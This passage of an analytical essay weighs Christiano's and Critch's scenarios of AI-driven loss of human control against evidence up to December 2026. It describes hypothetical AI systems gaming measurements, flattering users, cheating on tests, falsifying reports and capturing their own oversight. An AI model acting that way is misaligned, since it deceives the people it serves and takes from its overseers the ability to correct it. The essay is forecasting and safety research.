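Several people who commented on Critch's 2021 post couldn't see why the owners of the automated companies do so badly. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the management assistants and DAOs were simply not aligned with their own users. Christiano developed the objection at length, arguing that a firm whose AI really was trying to serve its shareholders could still automate everything, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. It could then give the proceeds to its owners, or spend them on food and oxygen if those ran short. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong.

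Looking after people does cost something, because a firm can't reinvest money that it has paid out. Christiano thought the cost was far too small to matter. If the average investor saves 99% of their income and someone else saves 95%, he estimated that the second person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In a simple model where a fortune's growth rate is proportional to its owner's savings rate, the loss is even smaller:

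remaining share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

In this model, the more generous investor keeps about 69% of their original share of a much larger economy. The calculation assumes that both investors earn the same returns and that nobody takes their property by force. Christiano thought war and insecure property rights were more plausible ways for competition to cause harm.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but expected the damage to happen earlier. In his reply, an automated chief executive starts out well aligned and regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. It warns that those decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating this way, but they never agree to,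 partly because of competition law.

Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. The warning applies only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Much of his disagreement with Christiano was about whether people could still correct them.

Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment, so he and Critch partly disagree about what the word means. But their accounts also differ on what an automated company would do if its board asked for a full explanation. In Critch's account, the board could get an honest answer but stops asking because asking takes too long, while in Christiano's, the problem starts when the AI knows the owners would object and doesn't tell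 them.

Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work checking takes. If a small team could correct a drifting system in a couple of days, Critch was right to call it slightly misaligned, and easing the competition between companies might be enough. If correcting it took a large part of the effort of training it, Christiano's description would fit better. Companies could measure this now by recording the work needed to check and correct each new generation of systems.

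Critch also argued that production is a simple goal, and that the parts of rival societies that pursue it might cooperate more easily than the societies themselves. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave away its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that served their owners faithfully could make the same deal, so this example doesn't explain why production should win. Christiano made the stronger case on this point.

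Carl Shulman doubted that governments would allow the outcome in the story. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about 40% of the world economy, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. Honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, and so few countries could strike a bargain. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk.

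Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would each keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. The stories don't include odds, so his reply is the closest thing to a forecast of how they end. His estimates still allow for as much as a 90% chance that humanity survives.

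The objection also limits what early evidence can show. Christiano expected aligned firms to automate fully too, so if firms that don't automate fall behind and human roles shrink, that would fit both accounts. The evidence would favor Critch's account over Christiano's only if people lost out while the AI systems working for them remained honest and willing to take correction.

### Takeoff speed

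Critch thought harmful processes of this kind could arise at any speed of takeoff. One commenter on his post argued that speed matters less for multi-agent failure than for failure by a single system. If a single system improves slowly, people have time to notice that it is dangerous and fix it or switch it off, so a slow enough takeoff removes most of the risk. A slow takeoff helps less when the problem is that countries and companies can't agree to stop.

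To use invented numbers, suppose a slow takeoff cuts the risk from a single system from 20% to 2%, but cuts the risk from many systems only from 15% to 10%. The total risk would be much lower, but most of the remaining risk would come from many systems.

The commenter still thought a slow takeoff was safer in both cases, because the slow versions of the Production Web require people to keep making the same mistake for years despite having good reasons and chances to stop. The commenter could find no exact historical precedent for that, though the response to Covid and the approach to the Second World War came close. Critch similarly said that a slower war gives more people a chance to make peace.

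If governments saw automated companies escaping their control and jointly restrained them, that would be strong evidence against versions 1a to 1c. It would be much weaker evidence against version 1d, in which the DAOs start building fortified factories before any government can organise a response.

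## How to tell an original claim from a later reading

A later reading is a claim that people credit to an early story although neither the text nor the author's comments of the time contain it. Supporters and critics both make this mistake, usually without noticing. Four questions catch most cases:

1. Did the author make the claim, in the text or in comments before 2022?
2. Does the person citing the claim keep its condition?
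3. Is the event of the same kind as the one the author predicted?
4. Was the evidence unknown when the author wrote?

A claim the author never made is a later reading, even if it is sensible. If someone repeats a claim without its condition, the claim may be the author's but not yet testable, because the condition has not been met. If the event cited as evidence is of a different kind from the one predicted, the prediction is still open. If the author already knew the evidence when writing, the claim is original, but its fit with that evidence is little reason to count it as a successful prediction.

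A claim can count as original here even if someone had thought of it before. Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in *What failure looks like* was novel. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that Part II closely follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older account of a treacherous turn.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science distinguish between predicting a fact and accommodating one, which means building a theory to fit what its author already knows. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) gives an example. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both lists match the first 99 tosses, but only the second person's prediction of the last toss deserves much trust.

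The person who watched the tosses would write a matching list with or without insight into the coin, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of that insight. The other person had about a 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ chance of matching 99 tosses by luck.

A known fact can still support a theory if the author didn't shape the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's 1915 theory gave the right figure even though it had no number he could adjust to get it, and physicists rightly counted this in its favour.

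Christiano's 2019 story was not that precise. He and his readers already knew that companies chase profits, that police forces manipulate crime figures and that game-playing programs exploit faulty scoring. His early claims fit these facts partly because he was generalising from them. He deserves credit for a prediction only if AI systems later do what he described and nobody had seen them do it by March 2019.

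It is hard to judge what people could have foreseen in 2019 once you know what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group of students the result, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

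| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate after hearing that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students thought the account had pointed towards whichever outcome they heard about. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the result, and they still rated its likelihood too high.

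Someone who has used a flattering chatbot will find flattery in Christiano's examples more easily than a reader in 2019 would have. A partial remedy is to imagine the opposite outcome and look for a passage that would have seemed to predict it. If there is one, the text deserves little credit for seeming to predict what happened. For example, if chatbots had turned out blunt and scrupulously honest, a reader could have quoted Christiano's remark that people would overcome the early problems "for a while" by improving the proxies.

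### Social-media feeds

Some readers thought social media was already bringing about the 2019 story. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that existing machine learning was clearly making the problems of Part I much worse. The reviewer niplav called attention-grabbing systems a variant of Part I and connected this variant to Wei Dai's worry that AI-powered "memetic warfare", or propaganda, could make everyone effectively insane. niplav had a moderately strong intuition that this was already happening.

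Christiano left propaganda out of his account. When Dai raised it in 2019, Christiano replied that it was a different problem and not about intent alignment as such. Dai found this puzzling, because propaganda looks like an extreme case of getting what you can measure. Dai's objection to how Christiano divided up the subject is fair, but it doesn't make propaganda part of what Christiano predicted.

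In 2020, Clarke used recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, to illustrate how AI might make people less able to notice that something is wrong. Clarke cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in *Human Compatible* that a system scored on clicks learns to change its users, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Clarke offered this as an example of one route to lock-in and didn't claim that the whole story had begun.

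In January 2021 Richard Ngo suggested to Christiano that Facebook's news feed steers the future, in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano answered that this was "roughly the same as a toaster steering the world towards more toast". He would have agreed with Ngo if the feed selected posts because they would polarise people in the long run. But he thought polarisation was a side effect of selecting posts for clicks, so improving the feed wouldn't make it better at polarising people, just as improving a toaster doesn't give it more power over the world.

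He thought A/B testing came much closer. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the version that does better. If it ran these tests on more people and for longer, it would steer the world towards whatever it was selecting for.

Russell and Christiano disagree about what feeds do, and an experiment could help settle it. On Russell's account, a feed might give up some clicks today to make a user more predictable next month, while on Christiano's it takes the next click and changes the user by accident. Whatever the result, feeds would not confirm Part I, because they lack the detailed understanding of the world that Christiano's systems have, and people were complaining about them well before he wrote.

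### Flattery and cheating

Chatbot flattery is a much better match for "You get what you measure", Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. There he distinguished between persuading someone and helping them work out what's true, and between improving people's reported satisfaction and helping them live a good life. He didn't mention chatbots, but a chatbot that agrees with its users because agreement earns high ratings is a clear case of what he described.

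The condition also holds, since developers choose their models largely by trial and error. Most of the evidence is newer than the prediction, which was made more than three years before ChatGPT's release. The prediction wasn't very daring, however, because people have long rewarded flattery.

A chatbot that praises a bad poem shows that a dishonest answer can get a high rating. People go wrong when they also treat such flattery as evidence for the end of Christiano's story. It is weak evidence about whether people will lose the ability to correct the problem, and Christiano expected widespread manipulation only "eventually".

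A comment's date can also affect how much credit it should get as a prediction. By January 2021, Christiano was telling Ngo that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people rated them. A coder should record that remark as an observation, even though it predates the cut-off.

The closest match for coding agents that cheat on their tests is in Christiano's 2023 talk, not in the stories. He described an AI system that anticipates the simple tests a person will run on its code and writes code that makes those tests misbehave. His 2021 story contains only the broader claim that systems will get good-looking results by methods they recognize their users would reject. Ryan Greenblatt likened a possible future takeover to the 2021 story but did not claim that the story had already come true.

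Programs that exploit a badly chosen score, such as the boat that collected power-ups, were familiar long before 2021. An agent that stumbles on a loophole in a test is much like them, so it adds little to what Christiano already knew. He predicted agents that cheat even though they recognise that their user would object.

### AI agents that trade

The companies in Critch's Production Web are hard to stop because together they can keep running without any outside input. Trade between AI agents can look like the start of such a web even when the companies involved still depend on people. For example, one company's purchasing agent might negotiate with another company's sales agent over a thousand office chairs, but people own both companies, people will sit on the chairs, and either company could go back to human buyers next week.

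Machines were trading with one another long before Critch described the Production Web, as the flash crash of 2010 showed. More trade between agents is therefore weak evidence for the Production Web unless the companies using them also come to depend less on people.

### What "Gradual Disempowerment" takes and adds

People often connect Christiano's first story with a more recent argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does the work instead, these systems no longer need people, and people's deliberate control weakens too.

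A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that get their revenue from sources other than taxes and can ignore their people. Paying everyone an income could make this worse, because people would depend more on a state that needed them less.

In his notes for *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, the blogger Jason Collins calls Christiano's 2019 story a "precursor to the gradual disempowerment thesis". That is fair, since both describe people slowly losing influence while the economy seems to be thriving. But Christiano's post doesn't contain the main argument of the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, that institutions serve people because they need people.

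Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's post for the claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee. Christiano did write that the world would become too complex for human reasoning, but the idea that machines will do business too fast for people is much more prominent in Critch's stories. Kulveit and colleagues also summarise Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. He rejected the picture of one system suddenly overpowering everyone, but Part II of his post ends in a "rapid phase transition" after which humans have totally lost control.

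The causes in the 2025 argument are closer to those in Critch's. Krueger, who helped write the 2025 paper, had already warned with Critch in 2020 about an economy that no longer needs humans. Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea further back, to the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described groups of automated corporations that form self-sufficient parts of the economy. The 2025 paper's own additions include the detailed treatment of culture and the account of how losses in one area cause losses in another.

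| | Christiano, Part I (2019) | Critch (2021) | Kulveit and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want | Companies compete to produce more | Institutions no longer need people's work |
| Do individual AI systems have to be misaligned? | Yes | Slightly, at most | No |
| What makes the loss permanent? | Mainly AI systems that seek power | People depend on automated companies that they can't stop | People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together |

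A fall in workers' share of national income would therefore support the 2025 argument without confirming Part I, because it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Rising wages would be weak evidence against either argument. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, questions whether this is a separate danger. It argues that if human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Most people might lose power, but the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies could ask honest AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it.

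The critique finds the argument most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and likens this version to Christiano's "going out with a whimper", perhaps with better-aligned AI. It also questions whether that state could last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Carl Shulman made nearly the same objection to Christiano in 2019, so this version of the 2025 argument shares a weakness with Christiano's story as well as resembling it.

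### What critics add

Critics also credit the authors with views they didn't hold. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Donald Hobson read Christiano as describing systems that people had checked and trusted, and that could learn only by trial and error. Hobson imagined a traffic-light system that sends drivers round in circles because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam, but that would never come up with a plan to hack another city's lights. Hobson concluded that such systems would be about as dangerous as modern capitalism.

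That may well be true of Hobson's traffic lights. But the objection doesn't apply to the systems Christiano describes, because they understand the world in detail, as he later confirmed to Ngo.

Neither Christiano's nor Critch's stories claim that good behaviour like that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would be hard to achieve. It is therefore also a mistake to count that behaviour as evidence that a prediction in the stories failed. Some people did hold a view of this kind, and one participant on LessWrong recalled thinking in 2019 that behaviour as good as GPT-4's might be hard to achieve. A critic there argued that if human goals are laborious and fragile to specify, getting GPT-4 to help people should have been intractably hard. The critic was attacking a cluster of ideas popular on the site, not Christiano or Critch in particular.

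Christiano's comments suggest the opposite. He told Shulman in 2019 that he expected "possibly-catastrophic AI to come only shortly before the singularity", meaning a period of explosive growth driven by AI. In his talk of 26 February 2023, about two weeks before GPT-4 came out, he said people would "probably be OK" if every system trained with deep learning turned on humanity at once. The talk can't establish what he meant in 2019, but it fits what he wrote then.

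These stories also allow for AI that understands human values, so it is wrong to say they assume it can't. In 2019 Christiano told Shulman that developers could probably stop AI systems from killing people by training them to produce outcomes that would look acceptable on video. To do this, a system must be good at predicting what people will find acceptable. The machines in his 2021 story go further and do things even though they can easily tell that their operators don't want them done.

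Even the older picture of AI catastrophe didn't depend on the AI being ignorant of human values. Rob Bensinger argued in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) that a very intelligent system could understand what people value without being motivated to act on it. A chatbot's good answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence against any of these authors' claims.

### Logging an author's later statements

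When an author says something new after the cut-off, it should go on the coding sheet as a new forecast with its own date. Christiano made several in his 2023 talk:

| Forecast of 26 February 2023 | Condition | How he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers produce fairly compelling demonstrations in the laboratory | The danger he describes is real | "a very good chance" |
| AI systems do much crazier things than they did in early 2023 | The danger he describes is real | A plain "we'll have" |
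| Some AI system does something crazy, such as disabling the server it runs on | None given | "very likely" |
| AI systems take over a single country | None given | He would be surprised |
| People keep using language models after one threatens a user's family | A model makes such a threat | "maybe an empirical prediction" |

Commenters on LessWrong have since credited Christiano with foreseeing the public's indifference. In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to die, and people carried on using language models. This supports his forecast about the public, but he imagined a model that threatens someone to avoid a bad rating, and Gemini's message served no obvious purpose.

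The new date also changes what counts as already known. Microsoft's Bing Chat had launched earlier that February, and its persona "Sydney" sometimes gave what Kulveit and colleagues describe as manipulative or hostile replies. By the end of the month, it took little foresight to imagine a chatbot threatening someone, so Christiano's riskier prediction was that people would carry on regardless.

A correct forecast from 2023 shouldn't raise the score of the 2019 story, and a change of mind shouldn't erase what the author wrote earlier. The same applies to comments from before the cut-off. In January 2021, Christiano told Ngo that his views had "changed considerably in the details" over the previous two years. His explanations in that exchange of what he had meant in 2019 belong with the 2019 story, but any view he had formed since then needs its own row, dated January 2021.

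## Which conditions in the stories today's systems meet

The stories include a few durations and probabilities but hardly any dates, and nothing in them was due by December 2026 based on dates alone. Whether a prediction can be tested yet depends mostly on what AI can do and how people use it.

### Dates and speeds

*What failure looks like* gives no dates. Christiano wrote only that he would be scared even if people had "several years". In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said the expected harm from misaligned AI would be higher if AI came soon, but he didn't say what counted as soon.

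In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's slow versions of the Production Web open with "Someday". He gives no duration until the point where automated companies are trading mainly with one another, when most of their human workers lose their jobs "within a few years".

Most of the numbers come from Christiano in 2021, and most of them count from an event rather than from a date.

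| When the clock starts | What follows | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The world becomes "kind of weird" | The singularity, or explosive growth driven by AI | 3 to 30 years later |
| Society invests heavily in alignment | The singularity | Perhaps only 5 to 10 years later |
| December 2021 | AI does most human tasks much faster and goes on to take most jobs | 5–10% within 10 years, about 25% within 20, about 50% within 40 |
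| AI doubles what people get done overall | Human labour is basically obsolete | 1 to 5 years later |

The first timeline has no clear start. Christiano wrote in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* that its length depended largely on where people drew the line. If the world became kind of weird when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a three-year transition would have ended in November 2025, and a thirty-year one would end in 2052. Someone using that start date could say that the three-year version has failed. If the world became weird in 2025, the three-year version can't be judged until at least 2028.

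Christiano's estimate about investment does not imply that explosive growth would arrive between 2031 and 2036 if governments started spending heavily on alignment today. He told Ngo only that it was quite plausible society would wait until explosive growth was that close. If governments acted earlier, perhaps after a frightening accident, that would show he was too pessimistic about them, but it would not bring the growth any closer.

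Only the estimate he gave Filan in December 2021 starts from a calendar date. Its first ten years end in December 2031, and he thought it at least 90% likely that AI would not have reached that level by then. If AI had already taken over most jobs by 2026, his estimate would have been too cautious.

The last timeline hasn't started. Christiano's first milestone was a world where AI makes people about twice as productive, or where the economy grows several times faster than in 2021. The world economy is not growing at anything like that rate. He expected the rest of the change to go quickly because the cost of getting AI to do a given task was halving roughly every year. In 2021 this hardly mattered, since cheaper neural networks did little to increase the production of goods such as cars. Once AI replaces human researchers and workers, halving its cost is more like doubling the workforce.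 He told Filan that he was more of a hobbyist than an expert on such questions, and that Yudkowsky would probably see a good chance of the same change taking only a month.

Other researchers who studied the stories didn't supply the missing dates. In August 2020, Clarke and two colleagues surveyed 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) and to say how likely each scenario was to be responsible. The options included both halves of Christiano's 2019 story. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario except "other", which was 20%. These answers don't show when respondents expected a catastrophe to happen.

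A year later, Clarke and SammyDMartin ranked the slow stories by how capable AI would have to be before people lost control, rather than by date. They thought Part II of the 2019 story required the least capable systems, followed by the Production Web, the 2021 story and Part I. The systems in Part II only have to stop people from taking back control, while those in Part I must also keep the world looking good by many detailed measures. The ranking implies that if all the stories were possible, the violent one, Part II, would happen first.

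### Six conditions in December 2026

The stories' later predictions depend on some or all of six conditions. In the table, "partly met" means a condition holds only in some places, or to a smaller degree than the predictions require.

| Condition | What to measure | Reading | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI understands the world and plans over long tasks | The length of task that AI can finish | Met for software tasks of about a day; partly met for longer or messier work | Sure about software, unsure about the rest |
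| AI handles most economic work and decisions without human review | The share of decisions that take effect before a person checks them | Unmet overall; partly met in software | Very sure overall |
| People can judge AI's work only by its results | How well experts judge work before the results are in | Partly met in software and some research; unmet in most other work | Unsure about research, moderately sure about the rest |
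| AI does the oversight | The share of checks that no person repeats | Partly met in AI development; mostly unmet in auditing, policing and defence | Unsure |
| AI speeds up AI research | The pace of improvement compared with an earlier period | Partly met for software research; unmet for building chips and data centres | Unsure how large the speed-up is |
| Society can't switch the systems off and recover | How long essential services could manage without AI | Unmet | Fairly sure |

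### Planning over long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and works out the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a task length of eight hours would finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a full working day.

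By December 2026 the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A day is long enough to falsify a quarterly report, as the factory does in Christiano's 2021 story. The financial adviser's schemes in the same story take much longer, since the adviser has to predict what a client will find out months later. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so task length would have to double about eight times to go from eight hours to a year.

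Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a long plan. Suppose a project has 20 day-long stages, and one failed stage ruins it. A system that completes each stage 50% of the time would finish the project about once in a million attempts, while one that completes each stage 99% of the time would finish it about 82% of the time. Real systems can often notice a mistake and go back, so the one-in-a-million figure underestimates them, but it shows why a company might let AI spend a day writing a program but not a month running a factory.

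METR's tasks also have clear goals and clear scoring. A system that runs a police force would have to deal with officers who disobey it, journalists who investigate it and criminals who change their habits. There is much less evidence about how well AI plans in such conditions, so estimates of its ability in messier work could easily be too high or too low.

Another condition in the stories is that systems understand what people would object to. Developers could test this by asking a model whether its user would accept a shortcut. A correct answer would meet the condition. Current models can usually answer such questions in ordinary cases, though they may do worse when the user's interests are complicated. If a model then took a shortcut in a separate test that it knew the user would reject, that would be evidence for Christiano's prediction.

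### Work that nobody reviews

Christiano told Filan that he pictured a world where machines did virtually all the important thinking. He compared it to having ten bad employees for every human, or 100 billion AI systems of human ability alongside 10 billion people. He also expected AI to be running most of the militaries that mattered, unless people were really careful. In 2026, people still run most companies, and armies still have human soldiers and commanders.

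The best measure would be the share of decisions, weighted by the money at stake, that take effect before a person checks them. Official business surveys mostly record whether a firm uses AI at all, which can make AI's role look much larger than it is. Suppose all firms are the same size, 60% of them use AI for 20% of their decisions, and people review 90% of those decisions. AI then makes only 1.2% of all decisions without review (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1), even though most firms use it.

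Usage data have a similar problem. More than a billion people use AI, but some uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, don't give it any control of the economy.

Software development comes closest to meeting the condition. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and people can't read all of it as carefully as they would their own. But people still choose what to build and can stop a project that goes wrong.

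To fit Christiano's stories, a system must both understand the world in detail and act without a person approving each decision. Trading programs have bought and sold shares without such approval for decades, but they didn't have that understanding, so they couldn't have behaved like the systems in the stories. An AI model that understands the world but only gives advice doesn't fit the stories either.

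The share of unreviewed work is small enough that even a large error wouldn't change the overall reading. It could rise fast, though. Christiano gave a simple model, which he called very unrealistic, in which humans and AI are interchangeable, human output grows by a couple of per cent a year and AI output doubles every year. To put numbers on it, suppose AI starts with 1% as much output as humans and human output grows at 3%:

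total output after t years = 1.03ᵗ + 0.01 × 2ᵗ

AI still does only about 7% of the work after three years, but it overtakes humans after about seven. Total output grows by 4% in the first year and about 52% in the eighth. Real growth would be less abrupt, because machines need factories, electricity and permission from regulators, and AI and people are often more useful together. But a low share in one year is weak evidence that the share will still be low a few years later.

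### Judging work by its results

In the 2021 story, people judge AI's work only by its results because even experts with plenty of time can't follow the reasoning. This differs from the more common problem of having too much to read, which extra reviewers could solve.

Theoretical computer science already has the ordinary problem and shows some signs of the deeper one. STOC, one of its leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video in which an author explains the paper. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. With the same number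 of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much attention.

A researcher who submits a proof without understanding it is partway to the position of the academics in Christiano's story, who study machines that AI designed. But the video rule makes sense only if reviewers can still tell a good explanation from a bad one. Mathematics also has a safeguard that doesn't exist for judging whether an investment plan is wise or a drone will protect a city. A proof-checking program can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, even if nobody understands the whole proof. A person still has to check that the theorem proved is the one they cared about.

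Proposals for safety research would make a better test, since nobody can check them by machine and the results may take years. Researchers could show experts pairs of proposals and ask which was better. Once other teams had carried out the proposals, the researchers could count how often the experts had chosen the one that worked better, and compare that with the 50% expected from guessing.

Such a test would need many proposals. With 100 pairs, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the experts might be barely better than guessing. With 1,000 pairs, the margin would be about three points.

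If experts did no better than chance over many pairs, people would already be judging such work only by its results, whatever they believed about their own judgement. Without a test like this, the assessment of research depends on weaker evidence, such as STOC's new rules.

Christiano told AI Impacts that evidence about something close to this condition could change his mind. He wanted to see how far AI systems learn things that simple overseers don't know, and whether they then exploit that knowledge to produce results that are actually bad. Learning such things would help meet the condition, and he predicted that systems would also exploit them in this way.

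### Automated oversight

Christiano thought people would come to need AI to monitor AI. Talking to Filan, he compared these systems to employees who care only about getting a good performance review in three years' time. If people can check on these employees only by asking other employees who also want a good review, the employees could all get perfect reviews forever by taking control of the reviewing. No human would be able to stop them.

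This condition is fully met only when people can no longer repeat any of the AI's checks themselves. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers during training and to look for suspicious behaviour by agents, and STOC lets its reviewers use AI. In each case people can still repeat some of the checks.

It is hard to check enough actions to show that an AI monitor rarely approves harmful ones. Suppose the monitor approves a million actions a day and people carefully examine 300 of them, chosen at random. If all 300 are harmless, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved actions are harmful, which could still mean almost 10,000 harmful actions a day. To lower that limit to 10 a day, people would have to examine about 300,000 actions and find none harmful.

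A company could keep humans involved and still depend on AI for nearly all of its protection against rare disasters. It could reduce this dependence by having people check the most dangerous actions more often, if they could identify those actions without relying on the same AI monitor.

AI companies rarely publish what share of these checks people repeat, so it is uncertain whether AI development meets this condition. The answer is clearer for the rest of society, where human auditors still sign company accounts and courts still have human judges. A police force or army might use AI to sort images or reports, but its commanders also have witnesses, officers and records that don't come from AI.

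### Faster AI research

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems design and test new AI systems and commission enormous computing clusters, while automated investors supply the money and robots do the building. Of these activities, only the software work has clearly begun.

The leading AI companies now leave most of their coding and a growing share of their research to AI, but this doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If coding takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before.

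A company could measure the speed-up by comparing how long its models take to improve by a fixed amount now with how long they took a few years ago. It would also have to allow for changes in its budget, since more staff and more computers can speed up research without AI. Some speed-up is likely when AI does this much of the work, but its size is uncertain, so the condition counts as only partly met.

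Christiano told Filan that one milestone for this would be AI becoming as good as humans at AI research. He imagined human researchers making AI systems twice as productive every year. Once AI matched them, it would be roughly as if a second team had joined, and the next doubling might take about six months. He used this to argue against a takeoff lasting weeks, since progress at that point would be only about twice as fast as before.

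AI could do most of a company's coding long before it reaches that milestone, because researchers also have to choose which projects are worth doing. A team that codes ten times faster but picks bad projects may not make much more progress.

Faster research leaves people less time to notice that the other conditions are changing, but it doesn't cause them to lose control in any of these stories. Christiano wrote that his 2021 story would be much scarier if progress were much faster.

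### Switching the systems off

Part II of the 2019 story ends after society reaches the point where it can't recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano didn't say how to tell when society had reached it.

A city could test this with a drill, switching off the AI systems in its water company and recording how long engineers needed to restore a normal supply without them. If homes had enough stored water for three days, the city could recover from a two-day outage, but a week-long outage would meet the condition for that city's water.

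A drill in one city would make recovery look easier than it is, because the city could borrow engineers or water from its neighbours. In a correlated failure, the neighbours would need help too. A realistic test would have to switch off many services at once, which is expensive and possibly dangerous, so governments would probably have to rely on simulations and smaller drills.

No one has measured whether a whole country could go back to working without today's AI systems, but there is good indirect evidence that it could. Hospitals, farms and power companies all worked without chatbots or AI agents until late 2022, and most of the people who ran them are still of working age. They could return to older methods, with some confusion and a good deal of lost output. Going back will become harder as those people retire and firms stop training replacements, which is the kind of dependency Clarke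 described.

Software companies might find it harder to do without AI. If AI has written most of a program and no employee understands it, the company may struggle to maintain it without AI. It could usually go back to an older version or write a simpler one, so this is far from an unrecoverable disaster.

Some models are available for anyone to download, and no government could find and delete every copy. That matters if the copies can do harm by themselves, but it doesn't make society dependent on them, because people can still stop using them.

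People who can switch AI off may still be unwilling to. Christiano told Filan that people might not take work back from AI because they had no other efficient way to do it, or because they weren't sure that anything was wrong. By the time they were sure, the AI systems might be able to stop them. In his default picture, humans lose control without fighting a war against machines. They are more like a very rich person who keeps giving orders, finds that nothing happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

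Companies that compete to build or use AI already have much to lose by stopping, as do governments that fear falling behind their rivals. This makes a voluntary halt harder but doesn't meet the condition in Part II. A country that could recover within a few months but chose not to switch anything off would resemble the middle of the 2021 story, where countries could still stop but each would lose too much by stopping alone.

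### Why one index would mislead

Combining the six readings into a single score, with one point for each condition met and half a point for each partly met, would hide which conditions are met, and that matters most. A country with brilliant AI systems that only a few laboratories use might score three out of six, and so might a country where simple, unreliable programs run every bank and power station. Part II of Christiano's story wouldn't be expected in either. The first country could switch its systems off tomorrow, and although the second might suffer a terrible breakdown, its programs couldn't plan to stay in power afterwards.

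We should expect a prediction to have come true only where all of its conditions hold at once. Christiano's claim that AI systems will get good-looking results by methods their users would reject requires capable systems and users who can't check everything, and both conditions already hold in software development. His claim that people will lose every independent way of checking on AI requires automated oversight across most of society. Critch's claim that people won't be able to stop the automated companies requires those companies to supply most of what people live on. These last two claims, about later stages of the stories, depend on how widely people use AI and how much they trust it to do, which are both far behind what AI is able to do.

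Christiano expected the gap between the two to stay fairly small. He thought that by the time AI matched humans at AI research, it would also match them at many other jobs, and people would have seen impressive uses of it for a year or more. He told Filan that he found the older picture of AI catastrophe implausible. In that picture, systems first become good at improving AI and race ahead inside a laboratory, before they have had much effect on the physical world.

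He was right that a large industry and many impressive uses would come first. But AI already does most of the coding inside the leading AI companies, while people still make most of the decisions in the rest of the economy. That is a little closer to the older picture than he expected. It counts only slightly against him so far, because AI may not yet match human researchers and its use is still spreading.

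If the gap keeps growing, most of the late predictions may never apply. In that case, Christiano expected the same basic problems to arise inside an AI lab. The fact that people still largely run the economy would then be much less reassuring than it looks, because the systems to worry about would be the ones doing research inside the AI companies.

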